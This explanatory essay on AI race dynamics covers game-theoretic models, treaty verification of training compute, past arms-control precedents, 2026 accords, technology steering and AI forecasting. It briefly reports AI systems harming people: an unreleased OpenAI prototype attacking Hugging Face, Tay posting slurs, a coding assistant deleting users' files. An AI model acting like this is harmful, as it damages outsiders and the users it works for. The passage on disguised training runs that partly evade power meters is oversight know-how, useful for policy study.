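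States compete less if public information shows that they are far apart in the race, but they drastically reduce safety if it shows that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

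The case for openness is even stronger if rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed of AI development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Their choices depend on *α*, the rate at which a unit of progress raises a company's own profits; *β*, the rate at which it lowers its rival's profits; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development.

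If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, because both earn more from racing together than from keeping pace with safety research. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between these limits, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research tends to favour pacing, because a company then gives up less growth by keeping pace with it.

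Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them. The longer they can hide them, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this period is short enough. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once, so it can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use that knowledge to make their restraint conditional on their rival's. AI companies observe each other repeatedly, so the later model seems closer to their situation.

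It is still very optimistic to assume that companies judge the danger correctly. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as a cost of disaster. If the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### When one side falls behind

An agreement may be hardest to keep for the state that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race. It assumes that pausing is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, both pause, both race, or either outcome can be stable. In some cases, the leader pauses but the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. A mutual pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

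Roussel and colleagues believe a pause is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. Their evidence includes polls, such as one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls are weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government weighs the danger. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

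A different model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gives a more hopeful prediction about the lagging state. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Experimental evidence on this is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so; in one analysis of 338 people, the odds were about 1.9 times as high. Players who were behind took more risks than those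 who were ahead.

These findings are exploratory, because the researchers had set out to test whether the size of the risk and people's attitudes to risk mattered, and found support for neither prediction. The setback also affected only the player who caused it, whereas a shared catastrophe might make people more careful or tempt them to leave caution to others.

### What inspectors would have to check

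If rivals slow down only when they expect others to, they need a way to check that others are doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs of a size that has already been carried out.

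The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to perform 10²². A hundred such groups could reach the higher limit in 18 days if they could exchange data fast enough.

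Inspectors would therefore have to find the chips, the data centres that contain them, and any forbidden training done there. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to locate than new ones, which inspectors could follow from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Electricity data and suppliers' records can help expose secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some searches would have difficulty finding sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still expose a developer that divided its training among small sites. But inspectors who watched only AI chips would miss training spread across thousands of ordinary consumer devices, if that is possible.

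The difficulty at a known data centre is distinguishing training from inference (running an existing model), much of which the treaty would allow. Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so one option is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this option promising and harder to fool than some other measures, but says it has numerous drawbacks. Like several other methods, limiting connections might fail if developers changed how they train models.

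Inspectors could also monitor data centres' power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this already usable for rough detection, but noted in April that no published study had measured how often it raises false alarms. Even if only 0.1 per cent of checks raised false alarms, monitors checking 1,000 data centres every day would wrongly accuse someone about once a day.

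Evidence on detection had improved by October. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that detects the regular rhythm of training, in which many chips compute and exchange results in step. It detected most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing power for the same result. The meter could therefore make cheating much more expensive, but only at sites where inspectors have installed one.

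Where no method gave enough assurance, the draft treaty would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Research on better algorithms would remain the largest gap in the agreement, even though Scher and colleagues would ban some of it. Carlsmith fears that countries would resume the race there, each continuing its research in secret because it expects the others to do so. He also asks what would happen if a country expelled the inspectors. One answer is to build approved data centres where other countries could attack them if the agreement broke down, but that threat could itself start a war.

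### Ozone, nuclear material and germs

Past agreements differ greatly in how easily outsiders could detect cheating and how much the parties wanted to cheat.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and rich countries paid for much of the phase-out in poorer ones. Cheating was hard to hide because scientists in other countries can measure these chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

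Countries had unusually little temptation to cheat on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. The treaty therefore shows that nearly every country can cooperate when each gains from doing its own part, but it is much weaker evidence about rivals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating.

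Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent for monitoring AI chips. States that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts, seals and films it. Its inspectors also compare buildings with their declared designs, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests for data centres.

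These checks worked best where states had declared their activities. Iraq was a party to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, which led the IAEA to seek wider access. In 1992 its inspectors caught North Korea giving a false account of its plutonium, but the country still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Under the treaty, states that forgo weapons can also receive help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a similar bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it.

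The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. When negotiators tried to add inspections, the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it expected inspectors to expose commercial and military secrets without reliably catching violators. Governments could make the same objection to inspections of AI companies.

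An AI treaty would combine the problems of the last two cases. Inspectors can count chips, as they can nuclear material, but research on algorithms is as easy to hide as work on germs. AI also has no close equivalent of the CFC substitutes that made restraint profitable.

### What rivals agreed to in 2026

In January Amodei thought even slowing AI substantially was untenable, but in September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate with each other on the speed of development and support global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing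 AI. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Four days earlier, the US government announced a regular exchange with China on superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November.

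| Measure | Who took part | What they undertook | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Over 1,300 computer scientists | Nothing; they made a request to the US government | None |
| Independent evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | To admit outside evaluators | None; each company made its own promise |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and outside auditing | None; it is voluntary |
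| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No limit on development to enforce |

None of these measures obliges anyone to slow down, but they could still matter in a stag hunt, where each player would slow down if confident that the others would too. Promises alone provide little of that confidence, because even a country that secretly intends to rush has good reason to promise restraint. In the worked example, such a country gets 0.5 if its rival slows down and only 0.35 if the rival rushes too.

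Evaluators and auditors may be more useful because they could reveal what a company has built but not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would help companies pace themselves, provided that rivals also learned what the evaluators found. But the accord covers only six American companies, and the dialogue doesn't give either government a right to inspect the other.

Chatham House, a London research institute, had explained before September why binding agreements were so unlikely. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House expected lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis had made inaction worse than cooperation.

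The dialogue shows that the two governments can at least talk, but it removes neither obstacle. Power meters may eventually help with China's, because they can detect training without giving inspectors access to the model, though they would not change American incentives.

### Who would control the inspectors

An agreement strong enough to restrain great powers could also be dangerous. A national regulator can approve AI systems without controlling them. Carlsmith thinks this separation would be much harder to maintain internationally because there is no neutral body to do the approving. The states that enforce the agreement's limits would probably also have the most powerful AI, and they might use the limits to keep everyone else behind.

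Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the initial members of an executive council with authority over the agreement, and the coalition could pressure states that refused to join. This is safer than control by one country because the two rivals would check each other. But other countries would have little protection if the two cooperated to dominate them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current course creates more.

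They could be right, since unrestrained development might also leave one company or government with overwhelming power. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that a slowdown would allow time to strengthen checks and balances. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness and giving the agreement an expiry date. But an agreement that is easy to end is less reassuring to a country deciding whether to slow down. Carlsmith also fears that one state will coerce the rest, even if that state is a democracy using AI to gain military supremacy.

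How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on the risk from AI itself. Suppose a restraint regime might turn into a lasting tyranny worth 0.2 on the earlier scale, instead of a shared order worth 0.75. With Carlsmith's extinction risks, the regime would be better than a race if the chance of tyranny was below about 66 per cent. If a race carried only a 5 per cent risk of extinction and the regime reduced it to 1 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 6 per cent.

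## Steering which technologies come first

Restraining AI as a whole requires an authority strong enough to bind great powers. A more modest aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones are ready before dangerous ones. A government or charity can start without its rivals' agreement. This approach can succeed only if people can influence the course of technology, which scholars have debated for decades.

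### Does anyone choose the direction?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The French writer Jacques Ellul held that people make choices, but under pressure to use whatever method works best. Later historians and sociologists objected that, in the detailed history of any invention, only people make decisions. They found rival ideas, dead ends and detours, and nothing that determined in advance what a bicycle or an aeroplane would look like.

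Dafoe worked on this dispute before he turned to AI. In 2015 he argued that both camps can be right at different scales, and he proposed a mechanism for the large-scale pattern, which he called military–economic adaptationism. If one state adopts a better weapon or a more productive kind of factory, its neighbours have to copy it or lose wealth and territory to that state, even if they dislike the change. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces people to take them.

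Farming spread even though the typical person's health probably got worse after the agricultural revolution and stayed worse for a very long time. It spread because farmers could feed larger populations than their neighbours could. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue similarly that modern states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. Most states use technology invented abroad, so their argument supports Dafoe's account of how inventions spread but provides less evidence about which inventions appear in the first place.

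Nielsen grants that the early stages of technology may have been close to inevitable, but he argues that the number of possible designs later grows so quickly that people can never invent most of them. For example, a protein chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen concludes that it matters a great deal which ideas and institutions guide the search.

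A large number of possible designs isn't enough to support this conclusion. Natural selection also tries only a minute fraction of possible organisms, and nobody steers it. Competition could likewise pick out the few designs that bring the most power. But Dafoe's mechanism selects only for competitive advantage, so it leaves people a choice wherever several designs perform about equally well. Governments can also change what counts as an advantage by buying a product, taxing it or making its maker pay for the damage it does. Steering should therefore work best where the safer design performs almost as well, and worst where the advantage comes from the danger itself, as it does with weapons.

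Dafoe wants people to focus their efforts to steer technology where the effect will last, and to avoid areas where competition will offset them. City planning is one area where early choices last. Once a city has spread out to suit cars, it is very difficult to give it a dense, walkable centre.

Expectations also influence the direction technology takes. Nielsen considers shared belief the most valuable accelerant of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Thousands of people have organised their careers around AGI, although it doesn't exist yet. Nielsen expects it would arrive considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War was in its later years. This influence of belief is one reason critics object to calling a technology inevitable. Dotson (2015) observes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic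 slant in determinism, since citizens have little to decide about something they believe they can't avoid.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who can change a technology may not know how they should. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

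Refrigerators went through both stages. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer to have in a kitchen. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and by then a worldwide industry relied on them.

There are already examples of the first stage in AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. In September 2025 their newsletter of the same name pointed out that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had thought imminent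 had not happened.

Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and keeping technologies easy to change. For example, a welfare office could buy AI from several suppliers and keep enough trained staff to do the work without it. If the system turned out to treat claimants unfairly, the office could drop it. Like Watney's approach, this works only for mistakes that people can reverse.

Fast progress also makes the dilemma worse. If regulators need 5 years to understand a technology's effects and the technology takes 15 years to become entrenched, they have 10 years to act on what they have learned. If it takes only 4 years, it will be entrenched before they understand its effects.

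### Three ways to favour protection

One response is to speed up protective technology without trying to slow the dangerous technology. A mistake then does less harm, because an air filter that nobody needed wastes only money. Bostrom goes further with his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it, especially those that protect against nature or other technologies.

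An invented example shows why the order matters. A new weapon takes 10 years of research. The defence against it takes 8 years of research and then 6 years of installation, so it is ready four years after the weapon. If each of those four years carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 19 per cent. Either bringing the defence forward by three years or delaying the weapon by three years would reduce the risk to 5 per cent.

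Now suppose that AI doubles the speed of all research but doesn't speed up installation. The weapon arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 10, so the gap grows to five years and the risk rises to about 23 per cent. Speeding up all research equally can therefore raise the risk if defence also depends on builders, inspectors and legislatures. If AI also halved installation time, the gap would shrink to two years and the risk would fall to about 10 per cent.

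Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc in 2023. The "d" stands for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He favours protection that doesn't put a central authority in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, software that is much harder to hack, and systems that let users add corrections to misleading posts. He later added legal liability for harm and an emergency mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

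Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean accelerating safety and capabilities together. This includes kinds of safety that companies have no reason to supply and that lie outside the AI system, in buildings, laws and public health. He mentions a wearable device that would detect a new germ and adjust the wearer's immune system. He also cites Carl Shulman's observation that space in a high-security biological laboratory costs only a few times as much as ordinary San Francisco property, so people could afford to make many buildings much safer from germs if biological disasters became common.

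| Approach | What it would speed up | What it would hold back | Who would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development (Bostrom) | Technologies that reduce the largest risks | Technologies that increase them | Mainly those who fund or regulate research |
| d/acc (Buterin) | Defences that work without a central authority | Very little, except in an emergency | Mainly those who build and use the defences |
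| Coceleration (Nielsen) | Capabilities and safety together, including unprofitable safety | AI that imposes large costs on others, perhaps through a tax | Partly institutions that don't exist yet |

The tax would charge AI companies for the danger their products create for everyone else. Nielsen admits its rate would be very hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, where people can measure the emissions, the US government's estimate of the damage per tonne went from roughly $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Nobody can measure the latent danger of an AI model nearly as well. Nielsen therefore suggests starting with narrow versions, such as a tax on security vulnerabilities.

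All three approaches have trouble with knowledge that can be used for both help and harm. Doctors use modified viruses to deliver a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a severe muscle disease. To improve such treatments, researchers have to learn how a virus can enter human cells without provoking the immune system, and someone could misuse that knowledge. The Arc Institute tried to separate the two uses when it trained Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, by excluding all viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms. The resulting model was very poor at designing viruses that infect people. But the institute released it openly, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly restore that ability with further training.

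Which approach is better depends partly on whether defence is possible. Buterin's proposal is attractive where an affordable defence exists, because it avoids most of the dangers of central control. If some cheap technology could destroy civilization no matter what defences people built, only holding back the research would help. Nielsen thinks self-replicating machines might be such a technology.

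### Who pays for safety

How much steering a technology needs also depends on how much safety its makers will supply anyway. Aviation is Nielsen's main example of what he calls market-supplied safety. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three broke up in flight within a few years. The crashes led de Havilland to strengthen the pressurised cabin, the windows and other openings against metal fatigue. Nielsen originally blamed the plane's square windows, but corrected this in March 2026 after a reader told him the story was a myth based on a widespread misreading of the accident report.

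The correction hardly affects Nielsen's argument, because he is interested in how the industry responded. Sales of the Comet never recovered, and its competitors studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50. A crash is sudden and public, and it kills customers, so an unsafe manufacturer soon loses business.

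Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he could change any one thing. He said he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong market demand for safety. It also shows that the market supplies only the safety that customers will accept. Governments also certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so aviation isn't a pure example of a market.

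Fire protection is different because an owner who saves money on materials endangers the neighbours as well as the building, and may never see a fire. As in Watney's comparison, most of the protection comes from the surroundings, and everyone has to contribute to it. Nielsen compares the fire code to a childhood vaccination schedule, which also protects people collectively. Many people dislike the code because it is expensive, and builders would often opt out if they could.

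The two kinds of safety can also work together. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, hesitated but then supported governments' move to phase them out, because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell them. Public rules were still necessary, but they were much easier to pass because a powerful company could profit from them. The rules also changed which product gave a company the advantage, which is how Dafoe's account suggests steering should work.

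Companies have commercial reasons to fix many of the familiar failures of AI. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. The embarrassment gave other companies a strong reason to train their chatbots to be polite. Customers will also notice if a coding assistant deletes their files, and they can switch to another product.

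Markets do worse when the buyer isn't the person who gets hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that hospitals bought from the company Epic to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients bore most of the risk. The tool performed well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, although a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it.

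The market provides the least protection against harms that are delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace to one company. If someone designs a dangerous virus with a model that builds on several companies' published research, none of those companies is likely to accept responsibility. The same is true if people gradually lose trust in what they read. The July attack on Hugging Face also harmed an outsider, but investigators could trace it to OpenAI, so the damage to OpenAI's reputation gave it a reason to respond. Liability laws could give companies a financial reason to prevent more of these harms, but only where a court can identify who caused them.

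Protection against the remaining harms usually requires surveillance, as it does for fires, epidemics and nuclear material. Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others will flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones. Someone has to read all those people's private conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers could try to judge users' intentions better by giving the AI access to their web history, but this would make the intrusion worse.

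A surveillance system also gives the people who run it power over everyone else. Nielsen hopes for protection that needs no trusted authority, including nuclear inspections in which inspectors might confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. He warns that countries are drifting into surveillance after each crisis, often under rules that law enforcement agencies design for themselves.

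### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI requires exceptional measures. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their terms, *invention* produces new AI methods, *innovation* turns those methods into products, and *diffusion* spreads the products through society. Invention can be very fast while diffusion remains slow.

The lag can last decades. Productivity barely rose for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar lag in software that makes important predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime. Most of the roughly 50 applications they examined still used decades-old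 statistical methods.

Figures on how many people use AI can overstate how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If diffusion stays slow, legislatures and regulators will have years to watch what goes wrong and correct it. Collingridge's dilemma would also be less severe, because people would learn about AI's effects before it became entrenched.

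Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep working, while nonproliferation tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so restrictions would have to become increasingly harsh. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect many systems.

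Most of the measures that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. The paper concedes that some others, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. It still recommends pursuing these cautiously and changing course if the evidence changes. That is reasonable for most policies, but it works less well for open models because nobody can recall one after its release.

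The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The two groups disagree partly about what kind of technology they are discussing. People had to redesign factories to make full use of electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the redesign needed to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They clarified that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, but that their view of misuse has a different basis. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm. The danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

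Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity because programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these programs, but defenders used them very effectively, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was much less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that restricting the best models may help, but they think open models will catch up within a few months.

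The economic evidence from early 2026 was consistent with slow diffusion. Thompson noted that US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But economy-wide averages can hide rapid change in a few places, especially in AI companies.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. The prototype involved was unreleased and did damage before any customer had adopted it. The damage was limited and repairable, as it should be in a resilient society. But slow adoption by customers doesn't protect people from what happens inside a laboratory.

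Their preferred policy, resilience, also requires a lot from institutions. A president can restrict an AI company by order, but resilience requires legislation, funding, and cooperation between many agencies, hospitals and local governments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the US government isn't good at this, and that by May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits. Institutional capacity therefore matters at least as much if AI is a normal technology as it does on the more alarming view. Competition might help build that capacity. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy, which would give governments a selfish reason to invest in it.

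### What current laws can change

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the direction of AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require its developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few companies would want to lose access to that market, so the possibility of losing it could influence how they design their models. But these powers mostly apply to models on the market, so they offer much less protection against a prototype that a company uses only in its own research.

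The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses. The rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example, will apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI in products already covered by other safety laws will apply from August 2028. The delay gives regulators time to improve the categories. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a label such as "high-risk" can cover both an automated decision about someone's insurance and a program that only reads scanned forms. But the delay also gives employers more time to build their hiring around systems that may turn out to be unfair.

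American states rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips. The law can still help regulators and the public learn about dangers earlier, when changing course is easier.

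Illinois has passed an audit law. Audits are more reliable than a company's own account if the auditor is competent and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Audits don't correct the problems they reveal, so their effect on the direction of AI depends on whether regulators, insurers or customers act on the findings.

Laws against present harms are easier to justify than restrictions based on forecasts. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that the case for treating AI as a normal technology is not an argument against laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Governments can also use older powers unrelated to safety testing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control over an AI company.

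Most of these laws aim to make dangerous AI safer or more visible, and do little to bring protective technology forward. Clarifying the law is another way to do that. Before 2016, American drone operators didn't know which rules applied to them. Once the aviation regulator set clear requirements, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Governments could similarly encourage the use of tools that screen DNA orders or repair hospital software by settling who is liable when such a tool makes a mistake. They would also have to pay for many of these tools, because the people who benefit most when an attack is prevented will rarely know what prevented it.

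## How AI could make institutions more capable

Most governments have too few skilled people to write safety rules, inspect companies and prepare hospitals for attacks. The foundation claim implies that AI could do much of the work that goes undone. Institutions could use it to judge what is happening, reach agreements and carry out their decisions. So far, the evidence is strongest for forecasting.

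### Forecasting

A user gives an AI forecaster a precise question, such as whether any American state will restrict data centres before September, and defines what would count as a yes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as a leading model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. The system reads the news, looks up how often similar events have happened and sometimes compares the answers of several models. It then gives a probability and explains its reasoning.

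In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and bots had forecast the same events over about four months, earning points for how accurate their forecasts were and how long they had been accurate. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

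*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a leaderboard from 20 August on which the leading bot had 661 points, the best two people had 621 and 588, and the next two bots had 557 and 533.

The people who enter the Cup may not be the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus chooses the bot team based on results from other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

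| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3 per cent less, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. The spring comparison covered 99 questions and had a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37.

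*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency that uses AI forecasts therefore has to know which systems to rely on.

A dispute over another test, ForecastBench, shows how hard such comparisons are. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those forecasters had also worked largely alone, and that superforecasters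 do better when they discuss and update their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial stake because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's other objection is that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 entrants reliably beat the price after correcting for the number tested. This counts against the human forecasters too, since the superforecasters' median was one of those entrants. The possibility of copying matters for institutions because most of a regulator's questions have no market price to copy.

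Many of those questions also concern the effects of a decision. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead about a decision's effect. Suppose a regulator inspects the 100 laboratories, out of 1,000, with the worst warning signs. Ten of these have an accident, but 20 would have had one without the inspection. Among the other 900, 9 have an accident. The correct conditional forecast is then 10 per cent for inspected laboratories and 1 per cent for the rest, although inspection halved the risk at the laboratories inspected.

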